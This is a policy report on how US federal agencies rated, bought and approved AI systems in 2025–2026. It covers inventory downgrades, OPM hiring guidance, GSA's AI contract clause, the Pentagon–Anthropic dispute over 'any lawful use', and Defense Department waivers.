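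score = 0.72 × title + 0.20 × description + 0.08 × bureau

Each part of the score ranges from 0 to 1, and the bureau is the office that reports the system. An algorithm then searched for the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest total score. One of the researchers checked 186 of these pairs by hand and accepted 170, which brought the total to 1,332. The hand check was necessary because correct and incorrect pairs could have similar scores. For example, the researcher accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same system, with a pair score of 0.51, but rejected "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which scored 0.48.

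The table shows what happened to the ratings.

| Rating in 2024 | Systems | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact but exempted | Not high-impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting only | 102 | 78 | 14 | 10 |
| Safety-impacting only | 17 | 11 | 2 | 4 |
| Both | 153 | 139 | 0 | 14 |
| All three groups above | 272 | 228 | 16 | 28 |
| Neither | 1,045 | 13 | 44 | 902 |

(Agencies left the 2025 rating blank for the other 86 systems in the bottom row.)

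About 84 percent of the systems in the top categories stayed there, despite a change of president and a new memorandum. The other 44 lost their safeguards, and only 13 systems moved up from "neither". Brookings, using a simpler match by agency and name, similarly found that 85 percent kept the top rating, 32 uses lost it and eight gained it. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the system was not a principal basis for a decision.

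Both counts probably miss some downgrades. If an agency renames a system and lowers its rating at the same time, the two entries may look like different systems and drop out of the comparison. Das and colleagues could trace 272 of the 351 uses in the top categories in 2024, so they don't know what happened to the other 79.

The public gained a little when 44 systems went from "neither" to "presumed high-impact but exempted". Nothing in their 2024 ratings indicated that they did sensitive work. Now readers can see that these systems fall in an area where safeguards are the default, and ask why they don't have them.

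Agencies often explain these decisions poorly. They had to give a reason in the inventory if they labelled a use "presumed high-impact but exempted", but not if they labelled it "not high-impact". An agency could therefore avoid giving one by claiming that a system had never been a borderline case. Agencies gave no reason for 18 of the 28 systems that moved directly from a top category to "not high-impact", and those 18 included every such system at Veterans Affairs.

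Agencies gave 109 written justifications for exempting uses in the 2025 inventory. Das and colleagues found only 69 distinct texts among them and suggest that agencies may have judged broad types of system instead of individual ones. Most of the repetition comes from the Justice Department, which used the same sentence, a restatement of the definition, for all 32 of its exempted uses. The other 77 justifications had about 68 distinct texts. Justice's sentence may be true of all 32 systems, but it gives outsiders no way to check. One of the 32 is LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial service for looking up people. Justice described its outputs in the same words in both years, yet rated it rights-impacting in 2024 and exempted it in 2025. The department left the question about an impact assessment blank in 2024 and no longer had to answer it in 2025.

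Other agencies gave reasons that at least concerned the system. Homeland Security argued that staff could use one tool's results only as investigative leads, and that travelers could decline face matching at airline check-in. The second reason is stronger because a traveler can act on it. The first depends on how much weight analysts give to a match, which the department did not explain. In several entries, the Energy Department stated only that the system was in development and that nobody had determined its impact yet, which is a reason to delay classifying it.

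Sometimes offices disagreed about the same product. PATTERN is a tool that estimates how likely a prisoner is to commit another crime. The Justice Department's grant-making arm, the Office of Justice Programs, rated it high-impact, while the Bureau of Prisons, which holds the prisoners, did not. Veterans Affairs gave different ratings to two entries for Vivid ultrasound scanners, though it had rated them alike in 2024 and described their outputs identically. Offices can have good reasons to rate a product differently if they use it differently, but they published none in these cases.

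### Changes in spring and summer 2026

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that several ratings changed around the April 2026 deadline for putting the safeguards in place. The Energy Department moved its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, to "not high-impact". The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with an AI system for managing records.

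The new ratings may well have been corrections. An office assistant that summarizes emails is not usually a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, and the first rating may have been too cautious. The timing still gives reason for suspicion, because the new ratings removed the duties just as they came due. Copilot is also hard to classify, because the same license could cover someone who tidies up meeting notes and someone who drafts a safety assessment.

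Homeland Security published its revised AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department explained some of its downgrades in risk level but not others. Customs and Border Protection gave no reason for exempting a mobile identity check for travelers, and it erased the answers it had already given about the safeguards. The department did explain its downgrade of a database of visa applicants that uses facial recognition to detect fraud, saying that the tool works as an advanced search function and is not a principal basis for any decision. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that studies technology policy, said that "the file gets thinner" whenever the department decides that a system is less risky than it first thought.

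The Transportation Security Administration moved one system the other way, raising the rating of a screening tool called Answer Engine to high-impact and publishing details of its safeguards. It did not explain the change. It also reported that an appeal process was "not applicable", which Bowman questioned because the tool could contribute to someone being detained or unable to travel. Even so, this change is the clearest recent case of an agency giving itself more duties.

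### One kind of tool, two answers

Reasonable officials can differ widely on hiring tools. In January 2026, ICE began using an AI tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to read résumés and score candidates. Homeland Security rated it high-impact, which fits Vought's inclusion of "pre-employment screening" on his list. ICE wrote that it would identify the tool's potential impacts during an assessment it had not yet finished. It had retired the tool by July.

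On 27 August Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), gave agencies advice that seemed to point the other way. In OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), he listed four groups of uses that are generally not high-impact:

- drafting job announcements, interview questions and similar material
- supporting the evaluation of applicants, which includes résumé screening
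- checking files for missing documents before a final offer
- analyzing completed hiring in aggregate

Kupor described these as OPM's views, developed in consultation with OMB, not as OMB rulings. Agencies remain responsible for their own decisions.

He accepted that résumé screening is presumed high-impact, and he did not claim that a human reviewer is enough to exempt it. He argued that the AI output is not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result, because those steps "supply the decision's own justification". In his view, if the official merely approves the AI output, that output is the real basis and the agency must apply the safeguards.

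Kupor set demanding conditions for tools that score candidates, as ICE's did. An official has to consider the whole application and justify the decision from the record. Each score must trace back to the applicant's own answers and to specific parts of the crediting plan, the agency's scheme for awarding points. If nobody can retrace a score, the use should count as high-impact even if a person certifies the score. GPT-4 can write a plausible explanation of a score, but the explanation may not match how the model produced the score, so it is debatable whether ICE's tool could have met these conditions. If it could not, Homeland Security's rating is compatible with Kupor's advice.

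The label now depends on how carefully staff will read the files, but an agency normally has to choose the label before the reading starts. Kupor partly dealt with this problem in the model text he offered agencies for recording their decisions. The text includes a commitment to reconsider if audits show that the review is not working, and it has blanks for the specific facts of the workflow, which is more detail than Justice gave for its 32 systems. But the text is optional, and staff in a hurry could copy it and fill in the blanks with generalities.

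OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, explained the motive for the memo in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. He said agencies had been "overly cautious" and tended to assume that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. He blamed incentives, because a personnel officer who tries something new may be accused of misusing AI, while other people in the agency benefit from faster hiring. Hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80, and an applicant who waits too long may take another job. His example was a tool that highlights the relevant lines of a résumé for an official, who then considers the whole application. The job requirements and the résumé still determine the outcome.

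That example is convincing, and unnecessary caution does have drawbacks. Starr based his diagnosis on conversations with agencies and gave no figures, so it is hard to know how common the problem was. Hiring offices may have been too cautious while immigration offices were not cautious enough.

In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the clear instructions but called the advice on evaluating applicants the "most striking example" of a wider problem. He argued that a tool that summarizes and recommends candidates will probably have a large effect on who gets the job, yet an agency may not have to apply the minimum safeguards to it. He and Kupor agree that the high-impact label does not prohibit a tool, but they disagree about how often the label should apply.

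Gizmodo's *AI Tool Reportedly Sent ICE Recruits Into the Field Without Proper Training* recounts an NBC News report that an AI tool at ICE sent some recruits with no law enforcement experience to a shorter training course. The tool had treated anyone with the word "officer" in their résumé as an experienced law enforcement officer, including applicants who had only written that they hoped to become ICE officers. It is unclear whether this was the same tool that Homeland Security had rated high-impact.

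Exempt hiring tools still face other rules. Kupor told agencies to verify, among other things, that AI-assisted steps apply veterans' preference correctly, are accessible to people with disabilities and leave a record that an auditor can follow. But in July OPM (2026) weakened one check on bias by removing references to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures from its regulations. Employers use these guidelines to test whether a hiring procedure screens out some groups much more often than others. The Justice Department's lawyers had concluded that the guidelines were unlawful because they encouraged race-conscious decisions. Without them in OPM's rules, more depends on whether an agency decides that a tool needs an impact assessment.

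### Choosing 50 files out of 1,000

Kupor's reasoning works best for files that a person reads. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, and the hiring office has time to read only 50 applications, which an AI tool picks. An official reads each one closely, ignores the tool's ranking and hires ten people for reasons that are all in their files. The AI output is not a principal basis for any of the ten hires.

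Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 applicants were excellent and the tool picked 30 of them. The other ten are among the 950 people whose files nobody opened. Even an official with good judgement can't help them, and an auditor who checks the 50 files will find nothing wrong. If most of the ten come from one group, perhaps because they describe their experience in unusual words, the tool has also discriminated against that group without influencing any decision the official recorded.

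Whether this tool is high-impact depends on whether leaving someone out counts as a decision. The official judged 50 people by reading their files and left out the other 950 based only on the tool's output. In a passage on how risks arise, Vought included cases in which AI "silently declines to take an action". But that passage is separate from his definition of high-impact AI, so an official who looks only at the people hired could exempt the tool in good faith.

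Kupor's conditions would probably not allow that. He asked for particular attention to decisions that remove an applicant from consideration, and he expected an official to reach each decision from the whole application. Someone would therefore have to read the 950 files too, and the tool would no longer save much time. A tool that highlights lines in a résumé can help an official read faster, but it saves far less time than one that decides which résumés to read, because nobody checks most of the second tool's work.

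A safeguard that takes less work is to read a random sample of the rejected files. If the office reads 100 of the 950, it has about a 67 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten excellent applicants. Finding one would be a reason to look further, though it would not show how many others the tool had missed. Kupor called for sampling to establish the accuracy of résumé screening, but Vought's memorandum does not require anything similar for exempt tools outside hiring.

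Many government systems sort cases in this way. The Social Security Administration uses one model to find disability claims that staff can probably approve quickly, and others to flag decisions likely to contain errors. ICE has a tool that summarizes tips from the public and helps staff find the urgent ones. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists this tool as not high-impact. A low ranking only delays a tip if staff eventually read them all, but it has the same effect as a rejection if they never get to it. Das and colleagues found that agencies had rated almost half of their sorting tools high-impact. For the rest, a person still makes each final decision, but the software has already influenced which cases get a quick answer and which get close scrutiny.

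Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all. That test would clearly cover the tool that picks 50 files, but it would also cover Starr's résumé highlighter, which may do little more than save an official some scrolling. The agency would then have to carry out all seven practices for the highlighter too.

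## How contracts and shared platforms set safety terms

Agencies buy much of their AI from companies, so many safety decisions end up in a contract or in the product itself. In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Berkeley law and technology scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argued that agencies make policy when they buy machine-learning systems, usually without treating it as policy. Whoever designs such a system must decide what it should aim for, which mistakes matter most and how strong the evidence must be before it flags someone. An agency that wrote these decisions into a regulation would normally have to publish a draft, take comments and give reasons that a court could review, but when it buys them inside a product, it follows purchasing rules that deal mostly with price and fair competition. The vendor's engineers may then make the decisions without anyone at the agency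 noticing.

A hypothetical fraud-detection tool screens 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. On a cautious setting, it catches 600 of the frauds and wrongly delays 2,000 honest claims. On an aggressive setting, it catches 800 and delays 8,000. The aggressive setting delays 6,000 more honest claims to catch 200 more frauds, or 30 for each extra fraud. Claimants and taxpayers might disagree about whether that is worth it, but the vendor may settle the question through its choice of default setting before anyone asks them.

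Mulligan and Bamberger wanted agencies to bring in experts, explain such choices and let the public see the politics in them. This could cause delays, since a regulation can take years and a model may be obsolete in months. No agency could consult the public on every software setting, but an agency could ask people once how many honest claims it may delay for each fraud it catches. That answer would still apply after the vendor replaced the model.

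### A purchase, step by step

The program office first writes down what it needs. If it asks for a tool to "reduce improper payments", the vendor can choose either setting, but a limit of four honest claims delayed per fraud caught rules out the aggressive one.

Payment terms also affect safety. Medicare's WISeR model tests whether AI and other technology can speed up coverage decisions for certain treatments, and Medicare pays the companies involved a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for quality. This gives the companies a financial reason to be strict, whatever the agency's written policy on access to care. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, warns that wrong flags could delay or deny care that patients need.

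Vought's memorandum requires an impact assessment before an agency uses a high-impact system, but the agency may have already signed the contract by then. Langevin reports that agencies and vendors have struggled to tell when in a purchase these assessments should happen. An agency has the most bargaining power before it chooses a vendor. If an assessor later asks for the fraud tool's error rates by age group, and the contract doesn't require the vendor to provide them, the agency must pay extra or do without.

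The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts, known as Schedules, that other agencies can use. These usually incorporate the vendor's standard commercial license as far as federal law allows, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. AI companies' licenses often restrict what customers may do with a model, so a company's rules can become part of a government contract by default.

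When an agency accepts an AI tool, it agrees that the vendor has delivered what the contract describes. If the contract sets no maximum error rate, the agency has little basis for rejecting a tool that runs but makes too many mistakes.

A vendor that hosts its own model can also change it after the agency has accepted it. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) gives an example of how little time a buyer may have to respond. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November. If the fraud tool ran on that model, the agency would have 61 days to test a replacement. The new model might delay a different number of honest claims at the same setting, and the tests from the original purchase would no longer describe the system in use.

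### The General Services Administration's clause

In 2026 GSA tried to settle many of these terms in one standard clause. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out on 6 March and drew heavy criticism from industry. GSA published a narrower draft on 17 June and issued the final text at the end of September. Since 19 October, contracting officers have had to include the clause in new contracts it covers, and they may add it to existing ones.

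*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) is the table's source for the June draft, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) is its source for the final version.

| Issue | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A contractor supplies AI or uses it on the contract | A large language model processes government data, with an exception for common products such as word processors | The government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature, including document and productivity tools |
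| Accuracy and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the "Unbiased AI Principles" | A duty to ensure compliance with them | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspending the system | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | The same | At any time |
| Cost of removing it after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | A cap that the contracting officer sets | At most 25 percent of the order's value |

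GSA issued the final text as a "class deviation", which lets it depart from its published regulations immediately. The deviation lasts until GSA withdraws it or makes it a regulation after another round of public comment. GSA's senior procurement executive had set out this sequence in January for a wider rewrite of the purchasing rules (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). He said GSA did not plan to publish line-by-line changes and encouraged people to use AI to compare the old and new texts. Still, the public had two chances to comment on this clause, more than it gets for most of the systems that agencies will buy under it.

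The clause gives the government the right to run its own automated benchmarks on the system as employees use it, and the contractor must make its best efforts to provide the means. This is valuable because a vendor's published scores usually describe a model with different instructions and data. The benefits agency could run 5,000 old claims with known outcomes through the live fraud tool, and repeat the test after each update. But the clause doesn't require the agency to test, and the agency gains very little from it without someone who can build the test and choose a pass mark.

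The rules on disclosure cover changes to the model:

- Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to both versions for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version.
- If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor must pass on the news within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available.
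- The contractor must report a change that materially weakens safeguards or makes outputs more biased or less truthful within seven days of identifying it.

The last deadline starts on the day the contractor identifies the change. A company that rarely tests its models will identify few such changes, so the most careful vendors may file the most reports.

Contractors must also provide a summary of the steps an AI agent took, such as the sources it retrieved, as far as the system records them. Zava quotes GSA's caution that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". An auditor could use it to see which files the fraud tool opened, but may not be able to tell from it why the tool flagged one claimant and not another.

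GSA's terms protect government data more firmly than they protect claimants from inaccurate outputs, for which vendors promise only "reasonable efforts." Both drafts gave the government ownership of what employees type into a system and what it produces, and they barred vendors from training models on either. The final version also protects records that reveal how the government works, even if only in combination. For example, a long series of questions about one foreign port could reveal a planned operation. When a contract ends, the vendor must delete government data, backups and any model weights it fine-tuned for the agency.

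The main contractor is responsible for carrying out the clause. It must tell the contracting officer about a material violation within 72 hours, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. On a $4 million order, the 25 percent cap limits the contractor's liability for removing a failed system to $1 million. That money covers the agency's costs, and a claimant whose payment arrived three months late would get none of it.

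### What companies and civil society objected to

Companies mostly objected to answering for things they do not control. In its comments on the June draft, Palantir, whose platforms run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of how a third party's model behaves, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected on behalf of firms that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The draft would have imposed duties on these publishers even though they might never see any government data (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

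GSA largely accepted Nvidia's argument, and the duties now pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Palantir's complaint is fair for flaws hidden in another company's model weights, but less persuasive for Palantir's own decisions, such as which models to offer, how to configure them and whether to test them first. If platform providers were not responsible for those choices, the agency would have to check a product it had no part in building.

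Civil society groups were more worried about political pressure. The "Unbiased AI Principles" come from a 2025 executive order, and the March draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an "ideological dogma" that AI must not favor. GSA removed most of this language from the final text. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) takes its title from the reaction of Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, to the change. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still objected that the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that people could interpret very differently. An official could use it to threaten a vendor over accurate answers the official dislikes. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology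 also saw some room for such pressure, but much less than in the earlier drafts.

### What "any lawful use" changes

GSA's March draft would have made a much bigger change to who decides how agencies may use AI. It licensed the government to use each system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also provided that a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Hegseth made a similar demand of Pentagon vendors in his January memo, and the draft would have extended it to civilian purchases.

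An "any lawful use" term removes the limits in the vendor's license, leaving an agency bound only by the law and its own policies. The government's lawyers decide what the law permits. A court may review their reading only much later, and only if someone finds out about the use and has the right to sue.

Government lawyers have concluded that some agencies may buy commercial records of people's phone locations without a warrant. A vendor whose license prohibits surveillance could object to an agency using its model to search those records, but a vendor that has accepted "any lawful use" could not object unless a court or Congress rejected the lawyers' conclusion.

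A use can be lawful but unsafe. For example, there may be no law against an office using a chatbot to rank tips about violent threats, even if the chatbot misses a third of the serious ones. Vendors sometimes forbid a use because they know their model does it badly, and an agency that overrides such a limit should find out whether that was the reason for it.

The case for the government's position is that vendors write their limits for the general public. A filter that blocks questions about explosives makes sense in a consumer app but could hinder a bomb disposal team. An agency also can't base its plans on a license that the company may rewrite next month.

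GSA's ban on refusals would not have required vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) identifies filters and other guardrails that act while the model is running as the likely target. A vendor might therefore have had to switch off a filter but could have left in place a tendency to refuse that the model learned in training. An official who got a refusal often could not have told whether a filter or the model's training had caused it.

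Both provisions had disappeared by June. According to Pullin and colleagues, the new license covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order. None of the changes Will reported in the final version restored the March terms. The final clause still overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service. A vendor's limit on use is therefore safest if the parties write it into the order, and an agency that wants wide freedom can describe the purpose broadly.

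### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The first major dispute over this wording was between the Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The two had signed an agreement in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department refused any restrictions beyond the law and gave the company an ultimatum to allow "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused, the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes this dispute as background to GSA's March draft.

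The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude its products on security grounds. Anthropic challenged this in court, and the rulings so far conflict. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that on 13 October the company asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

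The Pentagon's best argument is democratic. Voters choose a president, Congress writes the laws and courts interpret them, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. A company that can decide which lawful missions its software will support has a veto over public policy, and the next company might use that veto for a cause that Anthropic's supporters would hate. The department said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, but objected to letting a company dictate the terms. A commander also needs to know before an operation starts that the software will work, without asking whether the vendor would call a particular defensive system "autonomous".

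Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law has not kept up. Agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. On this view, the company was declining to sell its product for two uses, and the government could buy from someone else.

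The democratic objection is strongest against a company that hides its limits or invents new ones during an operation. It is weaker against limits that both sides can read before they sign, because an elected government can still refuse the contract. But refusing is harder when only a few companies make the best models. If all of them adopted the same limits, they would be setting rules for the government almost as a legislature does.

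"Any lawful use" has its own democratic weakness, because Congress did not vote for it. A cabinet secretary put it in a memo, and contract lawyers turned it into terms that the public may never see. Congress could bind the Pentagon and every vendor by passing a law on autonomous weapons or on buying personal data. Until it does, the two sides are using a contract to settle a question that Mulligan and Bamberger would want them to argue in public.

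The government could have ended the contract without calling the company a security risk. That penalty may make other vendors hesitate to ask for limits, including limits based on known faults in their models. The government's security argument still deserves a serious answer, because a company that can update a model can also weaken it, by accident or on purpose. But any vendor that controls updates poses this risk, and GSA's clause addresses it through notice, access to the new version and the right to test.

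### Tools that arrive before a task

The purchase of the fraud tool began with a task, but many agencies now get a general-purpose model first and look for uses afterwards. Under its OneGov program, GSA negotiates prices for the whole government. In August 2025 it announced that OpenAI would offer each federal agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1, and Google soon offered Gemini for 47 cents. Microsoft then made its Copilot assistant free for up to 12 months for agencies with its top-tier license.

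In October 2026 another company, (US)AI of Maryland, agreed to discount its software licenses and pilots for government customers until 30 September 2028 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). Cheap pilots are especially easy to start because Vought exempted small, certified pilots from the minimum practices.

A low price saves public money and lets staff try a tool before the agency commits to it. It also removes a useful check, because an office that asks for $1 may not have to explain what it will do with the software, as it normally would if it asked for $2 million. By the time the discount runs out, thousands of employees may have built their routines around the product, leaving the agency in a weak position to negotiate.

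Shared platforms have a similar effect. GSA launched USAi in August 2025 to give agencies access to general-purpose AI from several companies. Langevin notes that critics fear it could lead to hasty adoption without proper oversight. There is also a good case for it, because one central team can check security and compare models once instead of leaving every small agency to try. Employees with an approved chatbot also have less reason to paste government files into a personal account. But a central team can test only for general faults, because it cannot know, for instance, that a caseworker in one office will ask the model to summarize medical evidence and leave out whatever seems unimportant.

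The public records do little to fill this gap. The 37 agencies that named Microsoft Copilot in the 2025 inventory did not have to say who oversees individual uses. An agency could therefore report accurately that it uses Copilot to summarize documents without anyone having to find out whether those documents are sensitive, as asylum files are.

GSA's final clause may help a little. The June draft excluded language models in common products such as word processors, but the final version explicitly covers document and productivity tools. Agencies that buy an assistant under the new terms gain the right to test it. Agencies with older licenses may lack that right until an officer amends or renews them. The clause also does not require anyone to record what the assistant is for.

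Cities have run into the same problem with less money and fewer lawyers. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven American cities. They found that purchasing rules and habits, some decades old, largely determined which AI a city bought and who had a say in it. Formal competitions let staff question vendors about risks, but some AI came in by other routes, such as small purchases, free trials and new features in software the city already owned, and could miss that review. Interviews in only seven cities cannot show how common this is, but the routes closely resemble the federal ones.

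Some local governments bargain with vendors together. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José started in 2023, publishes model contract terms and a standard fact sheet on which vendors describe how they trained and tested a system. A town with $5,000 to spend can't make a large vendor negotiate, but the vendor has a reason to prepare answers if hundreds of towns ask the same questions. The fact sheet helps only if someone sends it, and staff may not think to do so when an AI feature arrives in a routine update to the town's email software.

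## How systems are approved under pressure for speed

An agency that has bought or built a high-impact system still has to approve it. Vought's memorandum, issued as the Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025), sets out four steps before launch:

1. The agency tests the system against the results it expects in real use. Staff who cannot see the code, model or data may instead query the system and study its answers, or send the vendor test data and ask for the results.
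2. The agency writes an impact assessment. It covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and a schedule for reassessing it.
3. An independent reviewer in the agency comments on the assessment.
4. An official signs to accept the remaining risk.

Vought required a signature only for the last step. The Chief AI Officer sets up the review process but does not have to approve each system. Large agencies also have an AI governance board that includes lawyers and privacy officials and is chaired by a deputy secretary or equivalent. Vought did not require the board to vote on individual systems.

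Letting the vendor run the test is the weakest permitted method because the agency then relies on the vendor to report its own failures. A vendor that keeps the test data could also tune its model to that data.

### What an authorization to operate covers

The system also needs a separate security approval, called an authorization to operate. Staff first decide how sensitive the system is, then install security controls, such as encryption and access limits, and an assessor tests those controls. A senior official signs to accept the remaining security risk, and monitoring continues after launch. The assessor would normally have no reason to check whether a chatbot omits a claimant's most important diagnosis from its summaries.

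Agencies seem unsure how to report these authorizations. In the 2025 inventory, they answered the authorization question for only 46 percent of the entries that required an answer. The Interior Department answered mostly yes in 2024 and mostly no in 2025, changing its answer from yes to no for 52 systems. Das and colleagues could not tell whether Interior had changed its process or only its reading of the question. They also note that an authorization may cover a larger system, so a "yes" does not establish that anyone reviewed the AI itself.

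The process can take years. Liz Young McNally of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, called it "a tremendous barrier" because of the time and money it takes (Defense One, *Pentagon's innovation arm looks beyond acquisition reform to speed commercial tech buying*, 2025). *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) reports that critics also consider it duplicative and ineffective.

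One of Hegseth's remedies is faster "reciprocity", in which one office accepts another's authorization instead of repeating the work. This makes sense for encryption, which should work equally well in both offices. But the first office's authorization is little evidence that a model will be accurate in the second, because a model that summarizes supply reports well may summarize intelligence poorly.

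### What leaders count each month

In the Department of War strategy of January 2026, Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to track and rank AI projects by "speed and impact" and report on them monthly to the deputy secretary. The office must also measure how much people use each system and how it affects missions. Those measures will be the main basis for deciding which projects get more money and which end. In a speech at SpaceX headquarters, Hegseth said the measures of deployment speed would become "the new benchmarks for programs across the department" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

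In the memo, Hegseth did not ask for a monthly count of errors, failed tests or incidents. "Mission impact" could include some of these, but only if the office defines it that way.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 that when a job has several parts and the employer rewards only the ones that are easy to measure, workers neglect the others. Suppose a project leader has 20 working days before the next monthly report. Spending 10 of them on tests would make the project look slower, while the accidents that the tests prevented would not appear in the report.

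Usage is also an ambiguous measure, since high usage could mean that a tool is valuable or that it keeps making mistakes. An analyst who asks a chatbot the same question five times before getting a correct answer generates five times as much usage as one who gets one on the first try.

### The Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board meets monthly under the department's head of research and engineering. It can waive requirements not set by statute and refer other obstacles to more senior officials for an immediate decision. According to War on the Rocks, the board's reach covers testing, contracting and hiring.

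The rationale for faster approval is that delay can also kill people in a war. Hegseth said the department now treats barriers such as authorizations and testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". He considers many of the rules relics of older technology. A project can also get stuck because several offices can each stop it but none can approve it. A board that can settle the matter in one meeting would help.

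Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who welcomed GSA's revised clause, told WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy risks trading oversight for speed. She noted that Hegseth's memo mentions no compensating controls, or substitute protections, for the Board's waivers. For example, an office that skips a test might limit the system to 50 users and check its outputs daily. In her view, oversight changes from the baseline to an exception that offices can negotiate.

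The civilian rules on waivers are much stricter. A Chief AI Officer must justify each waiver in writing, report it to OMB, renew it every year and publish a summary. Hegseth's memo sets no such conditions for the Board, so outsiders have little chance of learning what the Board waived or why. Tillipman's objection would be much weaker if the Board had to meet the same conditions, and its meetings could still be quick.

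Congress has somewhat limited the Board's power. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the defense law for fiscal year 2026. Many promote adoption, but others require the department to write standards and frameworks for its own use of AI. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) lists binding requirements for AI cybersecurity frameworks and for teams that assess AI. The Board cannot waive the duty to write a framework. Whether it could excuse a project from following one may depend on whether Congress also made the framework's contents binding.

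### The Chief AI Officer's two jobs

In civilian agencies, Chief AI Officers both promote AI and decide on waivers. MeriTalk reported that a White House fact sheet on Vought's memorandum describes them as "change agents and AI advocates" rather than overseers of layers of bureaucracy.

It is reasonable to argue that one officer should be responsible for both AI adoption and risk control. An office that only controls risk gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for useful systems, so it has a reason to refuse too often. An officer responsible for both has to weigh them, and still has a reason to take risk seriously because a scandal would also damage the adoption program.

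The argument works only if the officer's superiors care about both results. If they ask each month how many systems have launched, and ask about safety only after an accident, the officer has a strong reason to grant the exception. Vought's reporting rules help, but the reports go to OMB, which is pressing agencies to adopt AI faster.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

After the deadline for the minimum practices passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked their answers against their inventories.

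| Agency | What it reported | What was missing or had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | All practices in place for its one high-impact use, which removes personal information | It had paused or stopped any use that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Answers on safeguards for 90 deployed uses | It had retired four other uses or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Proper guardrails for its one high-impact use | Monitoring plans and the independent review were unfinished |
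| State | Some practices in place for two uses | No information on appeals for either; a third use had been retired |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Still checking its uses | Its one deployed high-impact use did not meet every requirement |
| General Services Administration | No uses stopped | Its inventory did not rate uses by risk |
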